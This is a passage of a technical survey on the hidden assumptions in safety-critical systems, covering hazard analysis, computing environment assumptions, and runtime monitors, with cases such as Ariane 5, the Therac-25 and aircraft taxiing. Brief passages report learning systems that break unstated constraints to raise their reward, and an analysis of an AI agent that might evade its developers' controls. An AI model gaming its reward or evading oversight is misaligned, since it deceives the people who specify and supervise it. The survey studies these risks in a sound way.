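The fourth step asks how that could come about. A late message is one cause, and the contract already covers it. Another is a message that arrives on time with the wrong content. Suppose the car is following another round a bend at 25 m/s, and the sensor picks up a faster car in the next lane. The controller receives reports of a growing gap and holds its speed. Meanwhile the car that is really ahead slows to 15 m/s. When the true gap is 28 m, the time to collision is 2.8 s and the guarantee has failed, although no message took longer than 100 ms. The contract needs another assumption, for instance

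□(|reported gap − gap| ≤ 2 m)

A contract that uses the single variable `gap` for both the true gap and the sensor's reading of it assumes, without stating it, that the sensor is correct. Stating this assumption requires splitting `gap` into two variables, and a verification tool can then also find runs in which the sensor is wrong.

In the fourth step, analysts also ask why a correct command might have no effect, perhaps because the driver is pressing the accelerator. The diagram also includes people as controllers, so the analysis can uncover assumptions about them, such as the assumption that pilots would quickly counter an unexpected nose-down command on the Boeing 737 MAX.

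### Negating what is written

Van Lamsweerde, whose handbrake example appeared earlier, developed a more logical method with Emmanuel Letier, called obstacle analysis. It takes each goal or assumption, negates it, and asks what could make the negation true. Given what the engineers know about the domain, Dom, a condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if

Dom, O ⊢ ¬G

and O is possible according to Dom. Negating the cruise contract's assumption gives ◇(delay > 100 ms), whose causes might include a crowded network or a slow processor. The engineers then break each of these down until they reach conditions whose likelihood they can judge. For every obstacle that matters, they can try to prevent it, give the job to a different part of the system, weaken the goal, as Jackson and Zave did with their turnstile, or limit the damage.

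Obstacle analysis needs a statement to negate. If engineers negate only the assumption about delay, they get more detail about delay. To find the faulty sensor, they also have to negate the guarantee, and the domain description, Dom, has to include the fact that sensors can pick up the wrong car. STPA does not require a formal description of the domain, so analysts can start before one exists, but they have to think of the bend themselves.

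Other engineers look for doubts about an existing argument. In many industries, developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. A defeater is a recorded reason why the argument may be wrong. Suppose a carmaker claims that the reported gap is always within 2 m of the true one, and cites a month of test drives. A driver's complaint about a larger error would count against the claim itself, and a badly calibrated instrument would count against the evidence. If all the tests took place on straight roads, the evidence could be sound and the conclusion still wouldn't follow. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University proposed reporting the number of doubts resolved out of the number identified, such as 8|10. The second number includes only doubts that somebody raised, so a team that looks harder may get a worse-looking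 score.

An assumption that is true when engineers write it down may become false later. Leveson therefore proposes assumption-based leading indicators. For each assumption, engineers choose a sign that it is weakening, a schedule for checking it, and someone who must respond. If a carmaker assumes that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s², it could track the braking performance of new models and revise the limit as brakes and tyres improve. A program in the car can detect some of these signs, but a person has to find others by reading test reports.

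### Assumptions that travel with a component

Reusing a component is especially risky because the new system may lack the conditions that made the component safe. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, examine proposals to sell software components along with contracts and reusable safety evidence. They argue that neither formal analysis nor careful listing by people is sure to reveal every assumption, because a formal model may oversimplify the world and developers cannot reliably list everything their software relies on. They call the premise that a contract's assumptions are complete "unsupportable", and want engineers to repeat the safety analysis in each new system, including a search for violations of unwritten assumptions.

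The best-known case is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The rocket's inertial reference system, which measures position and movement, was largely unchanged from Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, its software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, so the unit shut down, as its specification required after such an error. The backup unit had already failed in the same way. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and turned the nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

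The inquiry board found that engineers had considered this conversion for Ariane 4. They had identified seven variables that might overflow but protected only four, to limit the load on the processor. They judged that the others were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast. The unit's specification did not state the limit on horizontal velocity, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of its requirements. If the contract had included the limit, engineers could have compared it with the planned trajectory before the launch. The board recommended identifying all implicit assumptions in the code about the values it receives.

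AI agents also carry assumptions into new settings. *Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (Munir, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) lists several assumptions that designs for such agents rarely state: that tools work independently of one another, that the agent can undo its mistakes, and that errors show up near the step that caused them. These may be reasonable when an agent writes code and can run it again, but resampling a satellite image can destroy information that a later step needs. An agent that estimates the area of a flood might combine maps with mismatched coordinates and report a plausible but wrong figure. The paper relies on illustrative cases and does not measure how often such errors happen.

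Training can expose implicit constraints too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved. Some of these systems broke constraints that their developers had thought unbreakable. The paper illustrates the general problem with a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and may therefore hide things in the wrong cupboards, because nobody specified that objects should go where people can find them. Training tries many behaviours and reinforces those that score well, so it is likely to find a way to break an unwritten rule if doing so raises the score. The collection cannot show how common this is, because the cases were chosen for being surprising. It does suggest that designers of learning systems can leave fewer assumptions unstated than designers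 of a turnstile can.

### How much do these methods find?

Leveson and Thomas report on comparisons of STPA with older hazard analyses, such as fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through combinations of failures. In every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. In some, analysts examined a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. These comparisons are the most persuasive, because the right answer doesn't depend on the analysts' judgement. But Leveson devised STPA, and for details their handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops.

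In a 2015 controlled experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 21 students applied STPA and two older techniques to safety-critical software. STPA produced a wider range of safety requirements, but inexperienced analysts needed more time to use it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that might try to evade its developers' controls. Mylius concluded that STPA could identify causes that less structured analysis might miss. This was one exercise on a hypothetical deployment, so it cannot show how many real hazards STPA would catch.

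None of these results shows that a list is complete. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives scenarios a formal structure so that reviewers can look for gaps, but they look within the control structure that the analysts drew. If the diagram omits the mechanic who recalibrates the sensor, no scenario will mention her. Obstacle analysis comes closest to a formal test. A set of obstacles O₁ to Oₙ is complete for a goal G if

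Dom, ¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ ⊢ G

so that avoiding all of them guarantees the goal. The test is only as good as Dom, however, and a fact about sensors that is missing from Dom will be missing from the obstacles as well.

Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. In the audit in *Vero*, one AI system found 33 of the 38 defects and another found 30, with 25 in common. If the searches had been independent and every defect equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, leaving about two undiscovered. Two language models probably find the same defects easy, so they overlap more than independent searchers would, and the estimate is likely too low. It also covers only defects that the audit could detect. IronFleet's specification was true of the program and contradicted nothing, so an audit of this kind would have passed it.

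## Can the assumptions a system needs be computed?

Hazard analysis and obstacle analysis find a missing assumption only if somebody thinks of an event that would break it. An engineer who has a formal model of the component can also compute the environments in which the component meets its guarantee.

The following-distance rule of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues takes a bound on how hard the car ahead brakes and returns the gap that the rear car must keep. If the rear car instead always keeps 60 m, with both cars travelling at 25 m/s and the other values as before, the bound can be computed by solving the same formula for it, which gives about 5.5 m/s².

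This bound is still stronger than necessary. If the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s² for half a second and then holds its speed, it breaks the bound, but the rear car has plenty of room to slow down. The weakest assumption contains every behaviour that is compatible with the guarantee, including this one. In the notation of contracts it is the largest set A for which M ∩ A ⊆ G, and it is easy to write down:

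A_w = G ∪ ¬M

A behaviour does no damage if it meets the guarantee or if M never produces it. For any environment N, it follows that

M ∩ N ⊆ G if and only if N ⊆ A_w

The "if" means A_w is sufficient, and the "only if" means it rules out no environment that would have worked. But G ∪ ¬M only restates the question. Engineers need a finite description that refers only to what passes between the component and its environment, and producing one requires an algorithm.

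### Before the component exists

A specification is realisable if some component can meet it whatever the environment does. Reactive synthesis, which automatically constructs a controller from a formal specification, fails when the specification is unrealisable, often because the designers left out an assumption. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an algorithm that takes only the unrealisable specification and computes an assumption that makes it realisable.

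Without a fixed M, there may be no single weakest assumption. One of the paper's examples amounts to a gate that must either stay open until a lorry arrives or stay shut until a train does. Assuming that a lorry will eventually arrive is enough, since the gate can then stay open. Assuming that a train will eventually arrive is also enough, since the gate can then stay shut. But assuming only that one or the other will arrive is not enough, because the gate has to be open or shut before it is clear which will come. Each gate design has its own weakest assumption, so choosing an assumption at this stage partly means choosing a design.

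The algorithm treats synthesis as a game on a graph. Each state belongs to either the component or the environment, and its owner picks the next state. The component wins if the resulting infinite sequence of states satisfies the specification. Take a simplified version of the payroll program, which must get wages paid over and over, □◇ paid:

| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
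| Ready | program | Bank (submit the order) |
| Bank | bank | Paid (credit it), Ready (hold it), Closed (close the account) |
| Paid | program | Ready |
| Closed | program | Closed |

The bank can defeat the program by closing the account or by holding every order forever. The algorithm deals with these one at a time.

It first finds the states from which the program and the bank could still meet the specification if they cooperated, which are Ready, Bank and Paid. It then forbids every environment move that leaves this set. Here the only such move is closing the account. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the result is the unique smallest set of forbidden moves that secures the safety part of the specification without excluding any play in which that part would have held. Computing it takes time polynomial in the size of the graph.

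The program can resubmit an order that the bank holds, so the algorithm leaves the holding move in the game and instead adds fairness conditions. A fairness condition on a move says that if the game infinitely often reaches the state where the move is available, the environment makes the move infinitely often. The search starts with a condition on every environment move and drops conditions one at a time, as long as the program can still win. It can drop the condition on holding but not the one on crediting, because the bank could then hold every order. The computed assumption is that the bank never closes the account and that, if the program keeps submitting orders, the bank credits infinitely many of them.

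This search can end with more conditions than necessary. Suppose the program can also pay through an agency, where two clerks must approve each order in turn. A single condition on the bank is enough. But if the search drops that condition first, it ends with two, one for each clerk, and can drop neither. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They instead compute a set from which no condition can be removed. To test whether a given set is enough, they replace the fair choices with random ones. An option that has a positive probability and is available infinitely often comes up infinitely often with probability 1, so they can solve the random game in place of the fair one, which is harder.

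No program can succeed in this model if the bank closes the account. A designer who considers that too much to assume has to change the model, perhaps by adding a second bank. The condition on crediting is less useful because it is a liveness property, so a bank that credits one order a year satisfies it. This is partly because the specification sets no deadline. If it gave the program three attempts before payday, the program could not succeed after missing payday, and the algorithm would produce the assumption that the bank never holds an order three times in a row, which a designer could raise with the bank.

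Chatterjee and colleagues ran into the problem while specifying hardware. In a simplified example, a circuit must eventually grant every request, but it may not grant anything in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. The environment can prevent the circuit from granting requests by cancelling forever. An engineer might repair this by assuming that nobody ever cancels, but a circuit synthesised on that assumption would ignore the cancel signal. The researchers computed a weaker assumption that is still sufficient, though not the weakest possible. They could not express it as a temporal formula, so they gave it as a state diagram. Someone who knows the environment but not the mathematics would find it hard to tell whether such an assumption is true.

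They also require that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the component does, since otherwise the component could meet its contract by making the assumption false. An environment that chooses its moves well from the start can then always satisfy the assumption, but one bad move, even a permitted one, may put it in a position where the component can prevent it from doing so. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), on controllers synthesised for robots, describes an audit that searches for such positions by solving a further game.

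Problem size limits all of these computations. According to *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026), synthesis from unrestricted temporal formulas takes doubly exponential time. For GR(1), a restricted form of assumption-guarantee specification, the standard algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of states, which itself grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables allow about a million states, the cube of which is about 10¹⁸.

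### How far may people depart from the procedure?

Designers often have a component and a description of how people should use it. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) compute how far users can deviate from such a description before a safety property fails. They model the expected environment as states with transitions between them, and a deviation as a set of extra transitions. The result, Δ, is the set of all maximal tolerated deviations, meaning those that are not part of a larger tolerated one. There can be several, because two extra transitions may be harmless separately but harmful together.

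Their main case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients fatal overdoses. The nurse is supposed to type "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, press enter, wait for the message "beam ready" and press "b" to fire. The safety property is that the machine never fires an X-ray beam unless a part called the flattener is in place. If the nurse follows the procedure, both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, satisfy this property, so an ordinary proof under that assumption cannot distinguish them.

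Computing Δ does distinguish the Therac-20 from the Therac-25. The Therac-20 tolerates a nurse who selects electrons, presses the "up" key and changes the selection to X-rays. The Therac-25 does not, because the nurse can fire the beam before the flattener has rotated into place. Hardware interlocks prevented this on the Therac-20, but the manufacturer left them out of the later machine. Meira-Góes and colleagues repaired the fault in the model with a software change that makes the terminal ignore all keys from the "beam ready" message until the flattener is in position. The repaired design tolerates exactly what the Therac-20 tolerates.

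The researchers knew about the accidents when they built the model, so the case does not show that the method would have prevented them. The flaw is visible because the model includes the rotation of the flattener as a separate step. Still, a manufacturer could learn from the calculation that the machine's safety depended on nurses not correcting typing mistakes in a particular way, even though correcting such mistakes is ordinary behaviour.

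The other cases had similar weaknesses. A pump that lets patients dose themselves with painkillers tolerated four departures from the nurse's routine, but none in which someone unplugs the pump unexpectedly. A voting machine could not tolerate a voter leaving after entering a password but before confirming the vote, because a corrupt official could then change the vote, a fraud that officials in the United States had committed. A model of London's Oyster card system tolerated no deviation from the rule that passengers tap in and out with the same card.

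There are too many possible deviations to check one by one. The Therac model has five environment states and nine actions, which allows 5 × 9 × 5 = 225 transitions and more than 10⁶⁰ sets of them. Meira-Góes and colleagues add every possible transition at once, then work out which ones to disable to prevent a violation. Each way of doing this yields a tolerated deviation. The worst case still takes exponential time, but with a shortcut that skips redundant combinations, every case study finished in under five seconds. Without the shortcut, the algorithm exceeded its five-minute limit on all of them except a small teaching example.

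The deviations use only states and actions already in the model. The nurse can press the listed keys in any order, but she cannot do anything else, such as restart the terminal. The tool also lets designers add assumptions by hand, by excluding deviations they consider impossible or uninteresting. For the Therac, they excluded firing the beam more than once.

### Which mistakes may a neural network make?

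Proofs can cover only a few properties of a neural network that interprets camera images, because the network is so large. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating the network as part of the environment and computing what the rest of the system needs from it.

They applied this to an experimental system that keeps an aeroplane on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from camera images how far the aeroplane is from the line and at what angle it is heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The guarantee is that the aeroplane stays within 8 m of the line and never turns more than 35° away from it. The component consists of the controller and a model of how the aeroplane moves, while the camera and the network belong to the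 environment.

The researchers first confirmed that the system is safe if every estimate is correct. They then let the estimates take any value and marked the states in which the guarantee fails. The algorithm works backwards from these and also marks every state from which the component can reach a failure before another estimate can prevent it. Removing the marked states leaves a small machine that accepts exactly the sequences that keep the aeroplane safe.

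In the coarsest version of the model, there are three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings, so the network can give nine different estimates. The number it can safely give depends on where the aeroplane really is:

| True state of the aeroplane | Safe estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Centre, heading straight | 9 |
| Right of centre, heading straight | 6 |
| Right of centre, heading further right | 3 |

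In the last row, the aeroplane must turn left at once, and three estimates make the controller do that. One is correct, one has the right heading but puts the aeroplane near the centre, and one has the right position but has the aeroplane heading straight. The network can therefore misjudge the position or the heading slightly, but not both. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images. If errors in position and heading are independent, as their model assumes, these rates imply that the network's estimate in this state would be fully correct about 31% of the time and safe about 74% of the time. Counting only correct estimates would therefore understate how well the network serves this controller, although a network that gives a dangerous estimate about a quarter of the time is still a poor one.

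The computed assumptions were much smaller than the component. In the coarsest model, the component has 99 states and the assumption, which refers only to the estimates, has 7. With 101 positions, the network can give 303 different estimates and the component has 92,709 states, but the assumption has only 301. The calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. An industrial partner uses conditions like those in the table to help write requirements for the network.

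None of this shows that the network meets the requirements. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible to prove, because a proof would have to cover the network, the camera and the effects of light and weather on the images. They propose using the assumption to test and train the network, and to monitor it in operation.

The table is also difficult to monitor because it refers to the aeroplane's true position, which the system knows only through the network's estimates. The researchers computed another version that mentions only the estimates. For example, if the aeroplane starts from the centre and one estimate makes the controller turn right, the next must make it turn left. This is a kind of dead reckoning, which infers the aeroplane's position from the commands it has received. It is correct if the aeroplane's starting position and movement match the model. If a wet surface makes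 the aeroplane turn less sharply than the model predicts, the estimates could satisfy the computed assumption while the aeroplane leaves the taxiway.

The method also needs an exact model of the component. The taxiing system has one because its controller is simple and its neural network is part of the environment. In the purchasing agent, the neural network is the component, and nobody has a small, exact model of it. A designer could make the component a small program, such as one that blocks any order above a spending limit, and treat the AI agent as part of the environment. The assumption would then be computable, but the guarantee would cover only what the program controls.

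### Assumptions that the system can check

In 2016, Seshia and colleagues proposed extracting from a system the assumptions it makes about its environment, a general strategy they call introspective environment modelling. They suggest doing this during design, for example while synthesising the controller, and updating the environment model with real-world data. They would accept a stronger assumption if the system can monitor it. At the time of the proposal, they had shown the strategy to be feasible only in simple cases.

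In the taxiing system, an assumption that mentions only estimates can be monitored, but it is stronger than one that also mentions the true position. Several true positions can produce the same estimate, and the assumption has to be safe for all of them. Sometimes no assumption about the estimates alone is enough. When a full assumption is too hard to monitor, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) proposes looking for several that are easier to monitor and together imply it.

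For models with continuous signals and arithmetic, an exact weakest assumption may be infeasible to compute, but engineers can learn an approximate one. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that searches for candidate conditions on a system's inputs and tests them with a model checker, a tool that explores a model's possible behaviours. The method can favour soundness, so that the guarantee holds whenever the condition does, or informativeness, so that the condition excludes few harmless inputs. On an industrial model, the learned assumptions were close enough to those engineers had written by hand to be useful in practice.

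Engineers' assumptions are a sensible benchmark for a formula, but both can omit the same condition. The self-steering car's model describes the driver only by whether their hands are on the wheel, so even a perfect algorithm could not return the condition that the driver is ready to drive, though it might replace the guess of ten seconds with a calculated 6.2.

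## Can assumptions be checked while the system runs?

Nobody can prove in advance that a driver will respond or that a bank will credit an order, but a program can watch for the moment when they fail to. Such a program is a monitor. It reads signals from a running system and reports any violation of a stated property. A plain contract leaves the component free to do anything outside A. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that adding a monitor for A in effect strengthens the contract to

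(A → G) ∧ (¬A → alarm)

A user could then rely on the guarantee G until an alarm sounds, but only if every violation of the assumption sets off the alarm. The paper's own example shows how a violation can go undetected.

### Building the monitor

The example is a program that adds up the distance travelled from a stream of GPS readings. Its contract assumes that each reading is on its own line and consists of a time, a latitude between −90 and 90 and a longitude between −180 and 180, and that the times never decrease. The program reads the stream through a standard input library. The researchers treat the library's code as a black box, so the monitor can check only the values that the library passes on.

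To build the monitor, an algorithm turns each library call in the program's source code into a step of a state machine, which specifies the order in which numbers should arrive. An engineer then adds limits on their values, largely by hand. Before deployment, a second proof shows that every stream that meets the contract's assumption also passes the monitor. This proof has to include a model of the library, because the library may skip line breaks. The proof rules out false alarms but not missed violations.

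Sokolsky and colleagues compare two versions of the program, both of which pass this check, and change the input in two ways:

| Change in the input | Version that reads number by number | Version that reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| An upgraded sensor adds altitude to each reading | Takes the altitude for the next time; probably a stream of alarms | Ignores the altitude; correct result |
| The line breaks disappear | Correct result | Uses only the first reading; wrong result and no alarm |

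In the bottom right case, the program treats the whole stream as one line and drops everything after the first three numbers. Those three numbers are within their limits, so the monitor reports nothing. The researchers suggest computing the set of streams that break the contract's assumption but still pass the monitor. Working out which of these streams cause harm is more difficult. A designer could also require the stream to end with a count of the readings, to reveal any lost readings.

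A monitor for the cruise controller's network could have a similar weakness. It would compute each delay by subtracting the sender's timestamp from the time of arrival. If the sender's clock runs 60 ms ahead, a message that takes 150 ms appears to take 90 ms, and the monitor accepts it.

### What a finite record can settle

A monitor has only the record so far, while an assumption covers the whole run. A common scheme in runtime verification, the field that studies monitors, therefore uses four verdicts:

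| Verdict | What it means |
|---|---|
| Permanently true | The property holds however the run continues |
| Currently true | The property would hold if the run stopped now, but later events could break it |
| Currently false | The property would fail if the run stopped now, but later events could still satisfy it |
| Permanently false | The property fails however the run continues |

For the assumption □(delay ≤ 100 ms), the verdict is "currently true" until the first late message, which makes it "permanently false". It never becomes "permanently true" while the system keeps running. For the assumption that the driver's hands are on the wheel within ten seconds of a request, the verdict becomes "currently false" when the car issues a request. It returns to "currently true" if the driver responds in time and becomes "permanently false" otherwise. Both assumptions are safety properties, so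 a violation always produces a permanent verdict.

The payroll program's assumption that the bank keeps crediting orders, □◇ credited, is a liveness property, and monitoring it never produces a conclusive verdict. The verdict is "currently true" when the bank credits an order and "currently false" until it credits the next one. If the bank stops crediting orders for good, the verdict is still "currently false" a year later.

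A monitor also checks only one run, which is weak evidence of what the environment would do in another. *Preliminary Results Towards Contract Monitorability* (Vella and Francalanza, 2016) studies clients of web services that do not trust, or cannot obtain, a proof that the server keeps its contract. Its monitors accept, reject or stop with an inconclusive verdict, and never revise the result. In one example, a bank's server decides whether a login is valid. A client whose login fails asks for the reason, but the server's contract does not offer one, so the exchange gets stuck. A monitor that saw only successful logins, even for a year, would have no evidence of this problem.

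### Alarms that come too late

Detecting a violation helps only if there is still time to act. The cruise controller can use a message's timestamp to detect within a fraction of a second that the delay bound has been broken. If the leading car reports at fixed intervals, the controller can detect this as soon as a message is overdue. On a quiet road, the car can then widen the gap before anything dangerous happens.

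Monitoring helps much less with the bound on the front car's braking. In the earlier example, the rear car keeps a gap of 78 m because its designer assumed that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the alarm arrives with the ordinary signal that the car ahead is slowing, and the rear car would have responded to that signal anyway. The alarm adds only that the planned 4 m/s² will not be enough. With the other values as before, the rear car avoids a collision if it can brake at about 4.4 m/s² after its response time. This is easy on a dry road, but if the surface allows only 4 m/s², the alarm cannot prevent the collision.

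Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, encountered the same problem in a simulator. They use one description of the environment both to limit the cases a verification tool explores and to generate the monitor, so the monitor checks the same assumptions the proof uses. Their cruise-control program receives four yes-or-no facts, including whether it is safe to accelerate and whether the driver is accelerating. Assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals reduced the proof from 949 states and about 20 minutes to 355 states and under five minutes.

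Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program so that it never overrides the driver. The property they had proved, roughly that a car which leaves a safe state eventually returns to one or brakes, now held only under the assumption about the driver. In the simulator they could cause a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor logged the violation as they accelerated. The log helps a developer running tests see which assumption to revise, but for someone in the car, the warning comes when the accelerator is already down. They say that a deployed system should then hand control to a human or a failsafe.

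*Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* reports how often alarms and crashes coincided in 288 simulated motorway runs, 62 of which ended in a crash. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta wrote contracts for the parts of InterFuser, an existing AI driving program, and monitored them during the runs. One contract requires the perception part to estimate the distance to other cars to within 2 m. Another requires the control part to brake whenever, by the car's own estimates, the gap to a car ahead is no more than the braking distance plus 1 m.

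The perception contract failed at some point in 169 runs. Even if these included all 62 crashes, the contract also failed in at least 107 of the 226 runs without a crash, so as a crash warning this monitor would have given many false alarms. Goyal and colleagues then looked only at the last stretch before each crash, during which the car was continuously in danger. The perception contract failed in 58 of the 62 stretches and the control contract in 52, which makes the monitors good at locating faults. In three crashes, all the contracts on the car and its parts held. Another car had run into it while changing lanes and dragged it forward, which the formal definition of a crash did not account for.

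Once it was in danger, the car could still have avoided the collision by braking in only one of the 62 crashes. Part of the reason may be that InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 m and the contracts count only cars within that distance. At the braking rate the researchers assume, 4.6 m/s², a car travelling faster than about 49 km/h needs more than 20 m to stop. Their definition of "too close" ignores the speed of the car ahead, so at those speeds any vehicle that comes into range is already too close.

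The researchers also monitored their assumptions about the environment. One assumption failed in 146 runs because other cars cut in. None failed in the last stretches before the crashes, which the researchers take to mean that the assumptions were correct. This is weak evidence, because those contracts require something only while the car is still safe, and the car was safe in just one of the 62 stretches. The monitors also used the true positions of all the cars, which are available in a simulator but not on a real road.

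### A check that carries a proof with it

Monitoring a safety guarantee itself cannot prevent the harm, because the check fails only after the harm has happened. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead checks whether a verified model allows the system's latest step.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller measures the water level x at least once every ε seconds and chooses a flow f between −1 and 1 litres per second. In the model, it never chooses a flow that could push the level above the maximum m before the next measurement, and a proof shows that the level therefore stays between 0 and m. The monitor takes two consecutive readings, x and x⁺, with the flow f chosen in between and the time t that has passed. The pair passes if neither level is negative and

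−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f t, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Suppose the maximum is 100 litres, the tank contains 95 and ε is 10 s. The controller may let in at most 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses that flow and the tank contains 99 litres after 8 s, the pair passes. If the tank contains 99.6 litres, the pair fails, because something other than the chosen flow has raised the level. A monitor that checked only for overflow would have reported nothing, because the tank has not yet overflowed.

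Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a state the proof covers and every consecutive pair of readings passes, the current state is safe. Each passing pair is a step the model could take, so by induction the model could produce the whole run, and the proof covers every run the model can produce. ModelPlex automatically derives the formula that checks each pair from the model and proves it correct. The difficult reasoning is done in advance, so the running system only has to do arithmetic. Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for models of cruise control, train control and robots that avoid collisions.

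In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the proofs to executable code and tested that code on commodity robots. The system must still check at run time whether the physical environment behaves as the model describes. The approach also suits the following-distance rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies in the same logic.

Real readings never fit an equation exactly, so Mitsch and Platzer widen the model to allow for sensor error, clock drift and disturbances to the flow. The monitor checks whether any disturbance within the stated bounds could explain the reading. If the sensor may be wrong by 2 litres, the controller has to leave room for 2 more litres. Wider bounds cause fewer false alarms but waste more capacity.

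A passed check also does not mean that the tank contains what the readings indicate. If the sensor sticks at 95 litres while the controller believes that the flow is zero, every pair satisfies the equation, even if a leaking valve is filling the tank. The theorem still holds, but its premise that the sensor is accurate to within 2 litres is false. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state, but it also needs a model of how readings relate to the true state.

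### Switching to a backup controller

A common way to respond to a failed check, called Simplex, is to pair an unverified complex controller with a verified simple one. A monitor sits between the complex controller and the machinery, and the simple controller takes over when a check fails. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex works similarly, but its monitors come with proofs and also test whether the physical world complies with the model.

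ModelPlex uses three monitors for this. The controller monitor checks each decision before it takes effect. At 95 litres it would reject a flow of 0.8 litres per second, since the tank could contain 103 litres at the next measurement. The model monitor compares the measured result with the model, as above, so it can report a deviation only after it has occurred. The prediction monitor therefore checks in advance whether any disturbance within the bounds could make the next state unsafe. If the flow may be off by 0.1 litres per second, this monitor rejects a flow of 0.5 at 95 litres, because the level could reach 101, but accepts 0.4.

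The backup also relies on assumptions. Mitsch and Platzer state that the real system's deviation from the model must have a known bound, and that consecutive checks must be no more than ε apart. Without a bound, they promise only a best-effort response at the earliest possible time. Suppose the tank contains 95 litres and the controller chooses zero flow, but the inlet valve jams fully open. The prediction monitor accepts the choice because it allows for a deviation of only 0.1 litres per second. The tank is full after 5 s, but the next check may not happen for another 5 s.

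The backup also has to work in the situation that made it necessary. Closing the inlet is a sensible response to a rising level unless the inlet valve is what failed. Similarly, a car whose monitor detects a slippery road may fall back on braking, which needs the grip that has just been lost. For the car with stronger brakes ahead, a prediction monitor would help only if its designer had allowed for 10 m/s². The rear car would then have to keep 86 m, and the original assumption would have been unnecessary. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* is equally careful about recovery: its result for violations of the model is that the fallback could recover if it acted when the violation began. (What a component still owes its users after an alarm is a separate question.)

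### Conditions that no sensor measures

A designer may need to know whether a driver is attentive, or whether a neural network that interprets camera images is operating in conditions like those it was trained on. Sensors and software can measure only signs of these, such as the driver's gaze or how much an image differs from the training data. An image of a stop sign may differ from the training data without affecting the guarantee that the car will not collide.

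*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, by Ivan Ruchkin and colleagues, proposes a way to connect runtime evidence about assumptions to a guarantee. Engineers first prove that the system is safe if a logical combination of assumptions holds, such as A₁ ∧ A₂. They then build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and calibrate it on recorded data. If a monitor is well calibrated, its assumption holds about 80% of the times it outputs 0.8. The engineers combine the monitors' outputs into one confidence that the guarantee applies. If both assumptions must hold and they are independent, the simplest combination is the product, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

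The researchers tried this on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. In one, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill in time. In the other, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 m from it for the next 30 s. Each system had one monitor that checked whether the state, such as the position, lay in the verified region and another that checked whether the motion fitted the verified equations. The underwater vehicle also had a 33% chance of a stuck fin, which breaks the assumption that its motion fits those equations.

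| | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| Ranking score of the state monitor | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Ranking score of the motion monitor | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ranking score of the product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Average calibration error of the product | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Worst overconfidence of the product | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The ranking score is the probability that a moment from a safe run gets a higher confidence than a moment from an unsafe one, and guessing scores 0.5. Combining the monitors therefore helped, although the product for the underwater vehicle still ranked about 18% of such pairs wrongly. Worst overconfidence is the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeded the true frequency of safety, so a stated confidence of 0.9 could correspond to a frequency nearer 0.7.

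Missed violations are more dangerous than false alarms, so the researchers also calibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the overconfidence, but the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.31 because the monitor gave low confidence to many safe situations. For the car, overconfidence hardly changed. The motion monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious in its readings of 0.9 or more, which people would be most inclined to trust. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using confidence as an early warning, not as the final judgement on safety.

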